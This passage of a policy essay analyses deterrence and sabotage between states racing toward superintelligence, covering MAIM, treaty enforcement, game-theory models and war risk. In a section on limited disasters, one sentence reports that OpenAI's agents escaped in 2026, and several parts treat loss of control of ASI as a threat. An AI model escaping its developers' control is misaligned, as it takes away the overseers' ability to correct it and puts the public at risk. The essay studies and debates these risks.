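A state could also try to limit a rival's AI without a treaty, by threatening to wreck it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues that great powers will make such threats anyway, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Three Americans wrote the paper: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. If the paper is right, states may enforce limits on each other's AI even if they never agree to a treaty.

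### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a government that sees a rival close to building artificial superintelligence (ASI). The rival may keep control of the ASI and develop weapons that overcome even nuclear deterrence, or it may lose control and put everyone in danger. They argue that the government would therefore disable the project before it succeeded. Each great power knows that the others think this way, so none of them dares to try for dominance.

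The trigger is a bid for dominance rather than ordinary AI development. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the clearest example, an "intelligence recursion". In a recursion, AI research runs without people, and AI systems design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI only assists human scientists. They think a rival would act when a recursion began, because a lead of a few months might then become enormous.

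A state would escalate its response in steps, first spying on the project, then sabotaging it covertly. If that failed, it could attack openly through computer networks, and then destroy data centres or their power supply. The next step after that would be a wider war.

Several measures are meant to keep a state from climbing that far:

- Governments would explain in advance which projects would provoke which responses, so that a target did not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war.
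- They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.
- They would avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- They would open data centres to inspection, partly by AI systems, and keep talking about where the limits lie.

Under the third measure, a country would leave its most valuable projects open to attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent, since it kept both superpowers vulnerable by restricting their defences. But unlike a missile defence, which has only one use, security against a rival's saboteurs also keeps out thieves. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that supporters of MAIM might want AI companies not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. A company with weaker security might have its models stolen by a criminal group or a third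 country.

### Where the line would be

AI advances gradually, without a signal as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, and no single step would be big enough to justify a Chinese attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable line because most forecasts put months or years between its start and ASI. David Abecassis, who worked on MIRI's draft treaty, has argued that getting from a recursion to ASI might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that better transparency would let states draw an earlier line.

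They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid. In a similar example from Delaney, Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it still holds back.

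In both of these examples, though, the rival can easily stay well away from the line. China doesn't need to attack the American grid to run its economy. But an AI company adds chips and automates more of its research because that is profitable, so it would approach a vague line in the normal course of business. The difference between AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them is also visible mainly from inside the lab, which makes a rival's progress even harder to observe.

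Hendrycks and Khoja write that if every other form of communication fails, a rival would still learn from early sabotage that it had crossed a line. That might work with a minor cyberattack, but it also means the rival might not clearly know the rule until it is attacked.

### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would act. Training AI is normal and legitimate today, whereas firing missiles at a data centre is not. Before attacking, China's leaders would have to be very confident that ASI would let the United States dominate them and that the Americans were close to building it. Even then, they might prefer the risk of domination to the risk of nuclear war.

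Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, and need little excuse to do the same to AI projects. They expect opinion to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their argument is convincing about spying and sabotage, which states already carry out against each other for lesser reasons. It is much less convincing about missile strikes, since no state has bombed a nuclear-armed rival to stop a weapons programme.

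States may also lack the means. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more vulnerable, because frontier projects need data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most labs is lax, and rivals could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. The two claims are compatible, because a state could probably disrupt one leading project for a while, but stopping a determined country's whole AI industry would be much harder.

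The legality of sabotage is also disputed. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research institute RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. They add that pursuing dominance through ASI "can be considered an act of war". Since training a model is not an armed attack under the UN Charter, their argument is better read as a forecast that norms will change.

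### Why a country would stop if sabotage only stops it

Perhaps the most awkward objection comes from Rehman and colleagues, who argue that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to give up its ASI project, because it loses the project whether it stops or is sabotaged. Wildeford and Delaney add that after sabotage the country could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere.

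As an invented example, suppose that success is worth 100 to a country, stopping is worth nothing, and a project that ends in sabotage loses 20 in wasted investment. If *s* is the chance that sabotage works, carrying on is worth 100 − 120*s* on average. The country should therefore carry on unless sabotage has at least an 83% chance of working, which is unlikely because the country can rebuild.

If the rival offers to stop too, and the country values a world where neither builds ASI at 50, it should accept once sabotage has about a 42% chance of working. With an offer of mutual restraint, then, even a fairly unreliable threat of sabotage is enough to make stopping the better choice. Delaney similarly argues that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also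 accept limits on itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the rival carries on. Having to spend money protecting its project would slow the rival down. Threats aimed specifically at recursion might push it towards safer methods. If it kept fortifying its data centres and refused to negotiate, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

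At that point the risk of war would be greatest, because the milder measures would have failed and the remaining ones would be more violent. Fortified data centres might also be mistaken for confirmation that a country was planning to dominate the world, when it was actually responding to recent sabotage.

### When computing spreads out

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think MAIM could work only for a time. Sabotage can disable a large cluster of chips, but it can't stop people from finding better algorithms or designing better hardware. Methods for training a model across many sites are also improving. Eventually a country could pass today's frontier without a large data centre that others could attack.

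Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that states which valued their mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing centralised. But such an agreement would need someone to count chips and look for hidden ones, which would make it an arms-control treaty with most of the same problems.

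MAIM might become more dangerous before it stopped working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that large projects backed by governments will probably have much better security than today's labs, and could use AI to find and fix flaws in their software. If hacking and covert sabotage no longer worked, a government that could once have delayed a rival quietly would have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that wrongly believes its rival is training the most advanced AI yet at a particular site, and considers firing missiles at the site to keep the deterrent credible.

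### Whether the victim would hit back

The target of sabotage might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be a worse provocation. They also describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its data centres and keeps rivals uncertain about its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

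Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. A state disables the project because it is dangerous, and the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent. This addresses the criticism that MAIM lacks the guaranteed second strike of nuclear deterrence, but not the fear that the victim will strike back, which is the main way MAIM could cause a war.

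Mazarr explains an important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each superpower knew that it couldn't escape destruction by attacking first, so both had reason to wait. Under MAIM, each side is supposed to be ready to attack first, and fears waiting. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs that are hard to interpret.

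Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from racing towards ASI. Hendrycks and Khoja are partly right, because a frightened government would have a motive for sabotage even if nobody had named the strategy. But a doctrine can make sabotage easier, because armed forces that have chosen their targets and rehearsed an attack can carry one out sooner. Their rivals will also find out about some of the preparations.

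Secret sabotage could also provoke retaliation against the wrong country. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has less hope of competing. If Russia damaged an American project and left no clear trace, it could avoid retaliation, and the United States might well blame China instead.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to America's "ongoing" efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Those efforts led to a much larger war the following February. Unlike China, Iran had no nuclear weapons.

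### What one estimate implies about a confrontation

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and puts a probability on each:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI | 70% |
| If so, China will take action against American AI that delays it by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

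Multiplying the three gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will hold back American AI in the way its inventors expect. The same figures imply a 42% chance that China acts, and a 17% chance that it acts and the United States doesn't back down. That last outcome is a confrontation between nuclear powers in which neither has given way, and on these numbers it is about two-thirds as likely as success. It need not be a war, because the Americans might carry on in better-protected sites.

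These are one researcher's guesses, and they depend on each other. For example, China would be less likely to act if it expected the Americans to fight. Delaney also thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would also prepare its society for AI-related disasters, and hide, disperse and defend its data centres so that a first strike couldn't succeed. This resembles the "rideout" strategy that Frelinger and Mueller propose. Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no government faces sudden defeat. If he is wrong, a government facing such a defeat would be strongly tempted to break its promise when the promise was most needed. Hidden and dispersed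 data centres would also be much harder to inspect if states later wanted a treaty.

### The CNAS study and its headlines

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, proposed that the US government prepare for decisions like these. Its paper *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama White House, examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might affect competition with China. One of its nine recommendations is an exercise in which officials would work through how they might prevent a Chinese AGI and when they should step in. Another is to create diplomatic channels for discussing AGI with China and with allies.

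The news coverage was mostly about bombing. The headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) presented the study as a call for an attack. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) was more accurate, since Stokes does want the government to consider strikes. At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, according to the Chinese-language site 华侨网 (2026), which relied on a *South China Morning Post* report. His options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, including strikes before China has AGI. But the study describes military strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien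 responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French technology site Developpez.com.

An exercise could well make a strike less likely. In 1964, President Johnson's advisers looked closely at attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it. Officials who rehearsed a strike on Chinese data centres might find, before any crisis, that they couldn't identify the right ones or that China would rebuild too quickly for the delay to be useful.

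The study's own findings also weaken the case for striking. Stokes concludes that building AGI wouldn't automatically make a country dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. He also finds that AGI is the guiding aim in Silicon Valley but not in China's AI industry, though Beijing is giving it higher priority than before. If he is right, a Chinese AGI project would be a poor reason to risk nuclear war. It would also be a poor red line, since Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend sabotage in principle, say that a rival wouldn't know what to avoid if the threshold were as empty as "AGI".

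In China, the idea of strikes drew more attention than these qualifications. Guancha (观察者网, 2026), a nationalist news site in Shanghai, put "extremely reckless" in its headline and accused the study of pushing technological competition to the brink of a shooting war. The phrase echoed the American arms analyst William Hartung, who said it would be extremely reckless to attack Chinese data centres over how China might use them in future. The commentary on 华侨网 acknowledged that a think tank's report isn't government policy, but argued that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere.

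Neither article speaks for the Chinese government, but they show a difficulty with MAIM's advice to explain threats in advance. Stokes proposed an exercise and warned about the dangers of a strike, but Chinese readers were told that a former White House official wanted to bomb them. A government that announced a carefully graded list of responses might be misreported in the same way.

### Data centres in the Iran war

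Iran has already shown that data centres are easy to hit. In the first days of March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. Banks and payment companies in the region had outages, and Amazon advised customers to move their data and software elsewhere.

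Amazon spreads its computing in each region over several sites so that customers can survive the loss of one. The attacks hit two sites at once, which largely defeated this precaution. They support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are vulnerable, at least to an enemy within drone range.

Iran's strikes on data centres are much weaker evidence about whether such a strike would start a war, because the war had already started. Iran was also firing at American bases, airports and energy facilities in the same countries that week. The Emirates and Bahrain later attacked Iran in response to the strikes on their territory in general, and nobody can separate out the effect of the strikes on data centres. A peacetime strike would start a war, or at least risk one, and the victim would be deciding how to respond to that one act.

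Iran also had a different motive: it was punishing the United States and its partners, not trying to stop anyone from training a model. Iranian media justified the attack in Bahrain by claiming that such sites supported the American military. The sites provided ordinary cloud services, mainly to customers in the Gulf. Losing them did little to slow frontier AI, so the United States had no reason to react as China might if it lost its leading AI project.

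The attacks may still make MAIM harder to operate. Companies now have an ordinary commercial reason to protect their data centres and spread them out, so a rival looking for signs of a bid for dominance would find it harder to tell whether these measures had a more threatening purpose.

### Whether a treaty would make the threats safer

Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a path to a treaty. They argue that states won't rush to open their data centres without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one. The ability to sabotage would also reassure each state that it could stop another from cheating. This could happen, but threats also give states a reason to hide what they have. If a country spent five years moving its chips to secret sites for fear of sabotage, it would be much harder to bring into an agreement based on counting chips.

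MIRI's draft treaty would keep much the same threats as MAIM but change the conditions around them:

| | MAIM alone | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies an attack | A state's judgement that a rival is seeking dominance | Credible evidence of work towards ASI, which the draft presumes from a breach of the training caps |
| What the attacker can find out first | Whatever its spies discover | Declarations and monitoring data as well, and the results of an inspection if the accused allows one |
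| What the target gains by stopping | Relief from sabotage | Relief from attack, and rivals under the same caps |
| What pushes a state to attack | Fear of the rival | Fear of the rival, and pressure to uphold the agreement |

The treaty provides better evidence and offers the target more. As the earlier example showed, a weaker threat is enough when restraint is mutual. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also prefer enforceable agreements to deterrence alone. They suggest starting enforcement with severe economic sanctions, and note that few people have worked out concrete alternatives.

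The treaty's main disadvantage is the pressure to uphold it. Article XII permits attacks but doesn't require them, yet governments that had told their citizens a violation could end in human extinction would find it hard to do nothing about one. Under MAIM, a leader who doesn't want a war can decide that the rival hasn't crossed the line, and nobody can prove otherwise. A leader couldn't do that under a treaty with a published cap once a breach had been documented.

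A treaty would also produce more accusations, since it would forbid much more than a bid for dominance. Suppose that MAIM alone would lead to two serious alarms in a decade, each with a 10% chance of an attack. The chance of at least one attack would then be 19%. If a treaty led to ten accusations in that decade, each with a 1% chance of an attack, the chance of at least one would be a little under 10%. At 3% each, it would be 26%. With these invented figures, the treaty is safer only if each accusation has less than about a 2% chance of leading to an attack.

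A treaty between the United States and China could probably meet that standard if it had good inspections, relied on economic penalties and made no mention of force. Each country could still sabotage the other, and both would know it, but neither would have promised to do so. Most disputes would be about small breaches that gave nobody a reason to panic. A treaty that openly authorised strikes in response to such breaches might not meet the standard, although the record of arms control suggests that nuclear powers would be slow to carry them out.

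A country that refused to join the treaty would benefit much less. It would have no say in the caps and no agreed way to clear itself of suspicion. It also couldn't hope, as it might under MAIM, that the great powers' distrust of each other would protect it, because they would have agreed in advance that its data centres were a legitimate target.

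## Whether war is likelier without limits

Supporters of limits can reply that countries racing to build superintelligence might go to war even without limits. If so, a limit could cause an occasional crisis and still leave the world safer. The strength of this reply depends on what leaders think AI could do for the country that wins the race. The same beliefs would affect how hard they would fight to enforce a limit.

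### How a race could cause a war

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that in a race with China, the United States could lose, provoke a war, or help create AI that nobody controls. They think loss of control could be far worse than losing or war, but they also describe several ways a race makes war more likely.

Without limits on AI, the automation of warfare could make war more likely. If each country rushes AI into its armed forces, commanders will have less time to think in a crisis, and a government might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that they won't, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launches. Automation might appeal most to a weaker state that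 is losing ground. Its AI could miss something that a person would grasp intuitively, or an enemy could trick it.

A race would also make it harder to know which country is stronger. Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading. One country might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. Both could then choose war because both expected to win.

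Finally, a government might fear that its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. AI might find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry a country's nuclear weapons, or make missile defence good enough to stop those weapons. Even if this fear were unfounded, it could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would worsen the dispute over Taiwan.

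A cap on training would do the most to reduce the fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead. It would do much less to reduce the risk from automation, since armies could keep putting permitted models into weapons and command systems. Even if everyone obeyed the cap, some of the risk that supporters of limits attribute to the AI race would remain.

Rendall and colleagues share Wildeford and Delaney's doubts that a nuclear power would go to war over AI, and add that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think a preventive war would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

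They don't argue for an enforced limit either. They see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could start one. They suggest that countries share research on AI safety, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If they are right about China, competition without a limit may be milder than "AI race" suggests, in which case a limit would do less to reduce the risk of war.

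### What Kennedy risked in 1962

Rendall and colleagues suggest that a nuclear power might still risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. After the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded their removal. He put the chance of nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to Katzke and Futerman's *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles after Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

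Leaders of nuclear states can take enormous risks, even over something less important than superintelligence. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, didn't think changed the military balance much.

But the Cuban missile crisis only partly supports the case for limits. The arms race helped to cause it, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to make up for an American lead in long-range missiles. But the immediate danger came from Kennedy's demand that a nuclear-armed rival give up weapons it was already installing. Kennedy was not enforcing a treaty, but a demand that China dismantle an illegal data centre could create a very similar confrontation.

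### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments know this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished.

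Katzke and Futerman look for ways the United States could avoid such an attack and find none that would help. China might not attack if it didn't understand the importance of ASI, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. Hiding a project of this size to avoid an attack would be very hard. China might also hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

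They conclude that the two countries face what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back than race, provided that the other holds back too. These are the payoffs to one country in their example:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still be enough. Katzke and Futerman doubt that enforcing a treaty would require air strikes, because once leaders understood the danger, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

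This depends almost entirely on the value of 2 given to racing while the rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect a lone racer to face war, loss of control or the collapse of its own democracy. A government that expected to control ASI might set it at 9, and would then hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that its rival would too. At 12, it would race whatever its rival did.

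In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of ASI if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, it will build ASI unless inspections bring the 20% below 10%. If it saw only a 1% chance of losing control, inspections would have to make it more than 99% sure that China wasn't building ASI.

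*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### A model in which greater danger doesn't slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. Tan uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI before a rival does. Neither country in the model can attack the other, so the paper is directly about the pressure to race, not the risk of war.

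Two countries are close to having AGI, and whichever deploys it first is the leader. AGI is worth *V* if it turns out to be safe, which has probability *p*. If it isn't safe, each country suffers a loss of *D*. Deploying it costs the leader *I*, and the follower receives a share *S* of the benefits. On average, the two countries get:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

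A country deploys first if that is better than following, which is true when *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*) and the follower's share is below half. The size of a disaster, *D*, doesn't affect this choice because a disaster would hurt both countries equally no matter who caused it.

Suppose *V* is 60, *p* is 50%, *D* is 100, *I* is 10 and the follower gets nothing. Leading is then worth −30 and following −50, so the country deploys AGI even though it expects to be worse off than if AGI didn't exist. Doubling *D* to 200 lowers these values to −80 and −100, but leading is still better by 20. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

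In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. In Tan's version, waiting has a payoff of about zero, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. With AGI, by contrast, waiting doesn't protect a country from someone else's mistake.

The result holds only if the winner takes nearly everything. Tan suggests that countries could agree to share the benefits. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the follower a 45% share would be enough to remove the pressure to deploy too early. This is a reason to build a limit around a shared project, like the one Scher and colleagues suggest for the end of their agreement.

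Tan makes an even more important assumption, that somebody will deploy AGI. Tan treats the race as already under way, with the rival's acceleration as the default. But a limit is supposed to make it possible for both countries to wait. If that outcome is worth zero and *D* is 100, a country should wait unless it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to deploy AGI. If *D* is 200, the threshold rises to 80%. Greater danger therefore makes mutual restraint easier to sustain once it is possible, which is the opposite of Tan's result. Tan notes that in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where countries choose before the race begins, restraint can also be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first.

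The model is more alarming when it includes war. In the original example, if a country could stop its rival's project with an attack and lose only 20 by doing so, attacking would be better than leading or following. With *D* at 200, the country would accept losses of up to 80 from a war. The same danger that fails to slow the race could therefore be a strong reason to attack.

Tan also thinks inspections would calm a race early on but could backfire near the end, because a country that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

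In the model, a limited AI disaster slows the race only if it changes the payoffs, for example by leading countries to share the benefits. Events in 2026 only partly support this prediction. After OpenAI's agents escaped, the company paused work on its most capable models, and the heads of several leading companies called for slower development. But no government has accepted a binding limit.

### Doubts about a decisive advantage

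These arguments mostly assume that ASI could let one country dominate the others, which several security scholars doubt. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Fearon argues that AGI probably won't undo nuclear deterrence. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence.

Fearon points out that a nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it. To gain a decisive advantage, a country using AI would have to find nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or stop them on the way to their targets. The weaker country could disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, use decoys, vary its plans at random, or even smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities.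 The attacker couldn't test a disarming strike before trying it. Fearon therefore thinks a decisive advantage is too unlikely to justify either an all-out race or an attack on a rival's AI programme.

Fearon also considers what would follow if AI could do anything that physics allows. He writes that the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary, since nobody could trust even their own government with that much power. He presents this conclusion as a reason not to base policy on that assumption, though some supporters of an enforced ban would accept much of the conclusion.

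In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) expresses similar doubts about conventional war. Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940 depended on a deception, and if the Allies had seen through it, they could have encircled the German army. AGI might identify the best plan available, but that plan would still be a gamble. In Ukraine, each side has found defences against the other's drones, some as simple as netting. Weisiger expects the first country with a military AGI to gain a real but limited advantage, so wars to stop a country from getting one should be unlikely unless leaders believe exaggerated claims about it.

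That exception matters a lot because governments act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same volume. Miles Brundage also warns there that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival could soon neutralise its nuclear weapons.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, aren't sure whether AGI could disable a nuclear arsenal, but think that question matters more than who builds AGI first. If nuclear deterrence survives, the first country to build AGI won't rule the world, but it might fight more wars in countries that its rivals won't risk a nuclear exchange to defend. If deterrence looks likely to fail, frightened governments might let more people order a launch, or might set their missiles to fire automatically, and either would make an accidental war more likely.

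Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how capable their rivals are. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten this period. By her argument, a limit that stopped everyone just short of AGI could prolong the danger for decades. A much lower cap, with reliable inspections, would reduce the uncertainty about rivals' capabilities.

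### Why these doubts cut both ways

If leaders agree with Fearon that the loser of an unrestricted race could still rely on its nuclear weapons, such a race is unlikely to cause a war. But China and the United States would also have little reason to bomb each other's data centres for breaking a limit. If leaders instead expect ASI to be decisive, both a race and a serious violation of a limit could look like threats to national survival.

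It is therefore inconsistent to predict that governments would go to war over a treaty breach but would accept a rival's bid for dominance in a race without a treaty, or the reverse.

| What the United States and China expect from ASI | War in a race | War over a limit |
|---|---|---|
| A modest or gradual military advantage | Unlikely | Unlikely, because a violation would not be urgent |
| A decisive advantage for its first owner | More likely | More likely if one side suspects a violation |
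| Loss of control, whoever builds it | Unlikely, because neither would want to build it | Unlikely for the same reason |
| One expects an advantage, the other a loss of control | More likely | More likely if the optimistic side breaks the limit |

Fearon writes that he has no considered view on whether AI could itself become a threat to global security. A president could accept everything he says about nuclear weapons and still think that uncontrolled ASI would kill everyone. That president wouldn't fear losing a military race but might fight to stop a forbidden training run. Most of the risk of war would then come from efforts to prevent ASI rather than from competition for power, and a treaty that authorised force could add to that risk.

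Rendall and colleagues criticise Fearon for appearing to discount superintelligence because nobody can properly imagine it. They point out that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. The same is true of a decisive advantage, although Fearon's list of countermeasures gives some reason to think one is unlikely.

If most governments treat AI as an ordinary technology, they may never agree on a limit. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) classes AGI as an information technology and notes that states have rarely agreed to binding controls on such technologies. Armies have used automation since the Second World War without any treaty to restrict it, and international efforts on cyberwarfare have mostly produced voluntary measures. This comparison may underrate AI that can act by itself, but it is a reasonable guide to how governments will respond if AI doesn't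 frighten them.

### What war games and surveys can add

No published war game, expert survey or forecast seems to compare the risk of war under an enforced limit with the risk in an unrestricted race.

Katzke and Futerman cite the closest available evidence, a 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues about a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising. In 43 games over four years, players acted as governments and companies developing AI. Countries that fell behind often ended up in direct military conflict. However, the paper reports the organisers' observations rather than the results of a controlled experiment, and the players didn't face the real consequences of war.

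Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a country that was behind would feel justified in attacking partly because no treaty would protect its independence once the winner deployed its AI. A promise to respect that independence might therefore reduce the risk of war even without a limit on AI development, if the country that was behind believed it. Researchers could fairly easily run the same game with half of the groups starting under an enforced limit. The results might show which rules led players to fight, though they wouldn't give a reliable probability of war.

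The other available estimates are researchers' own judgements. Barnett and Scher rate a halt as safer than a race but give no probabilities, and Delaney's probabilities cover only a world without a treaty.

### How much extra risk of war would be worth accepting

Even if a limit made war more likely, it might be worth having if it prevented something worse. Ignoring other costs for now, it is worth the added risk of war if:

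fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe > rise in the chance of war × harm of war relative to the catastrophe

"Catastrophe" here means a disaster that AI itself causes, such as human extinction, so that war isn't counted twice. This table gives illustrative figures for the largest tolerable rise in the chance of war, in percentage points.

| Effect of the limit on the chance of catastrophe | War is a tenth as bad | War is half as bad | War is equally bad |
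|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 5% | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Falls from 1% to 0.5% | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the invented example near the start, a limit with dangerous enforcement raised the chance of war by 1.5 percentage points. If war is half as bad as the catastrophe, that rise is easily worth accepting in the first row but not in the second. With safer enforcement, the limit reduced the risk of both war and the catastrophe.

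People disagree widely about which row is closer to the truth. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is almost certain without a ban, so he would see an effective ban as justifying almost any added risk of war. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could weigh the risks the same way and still reject the ban.

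How bad war would be compared with extinction matters just as much. If only deaths counted, a nuclear war that killed one billion of the world's eight billion people would be about an eighth as bad as extinction. For people who also count the generations that extinction would prevent, the fraction would be far smaller. Most of the wars considered earlier would kill far fewer people, though a raid on one data centre could grow into a much larger war.

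Both rows assume that the limit halves the chance of catastrophe, which may be too generous. Suppose the limit lasted ten years and then collapsed, and researchers had learned only a little about safety in the meantime. The chance of catastrophe might fall from 10% to 9%. If war were half as bad as catastrophe, the limit could then raise the probability of war by up to two percentage points before it did more harm than good. A war could also destroy the limit, because governments fighting each other would probably expel the inspectors and use all their chips for military AI.

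The calculation also leaves out what people would lose by waiting, such as medicines that more capable AI might have found sooner.

### Whether enforcement could lead to tyranny

Some opponents of an AI pause worry more about permanent tyranny than about war. As the cost of computing fell, preventing dangerous training would require more surveillance. Watching large data centres might be enough at first, but governments might eventually have to monitor ordinary computers and censor research on algorithms. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, so sustaining it for many decades might require something like a world government. Countries that refused to join might be forced to do so. The surveillance, and the habits of the people who ran it, could outlast the danger from AI.

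This objection is much stronger against an indefinite ban than against a limit that lasts several years and covers only big clusters of chips. MIRI's draft doesn't create a world police force, and the veto that makes its council so bad at settling disputes also stops either great power from using the council to rule the other. But the draft does restrict research, and there could be pressure to extend a modest limit as training became cheaper.

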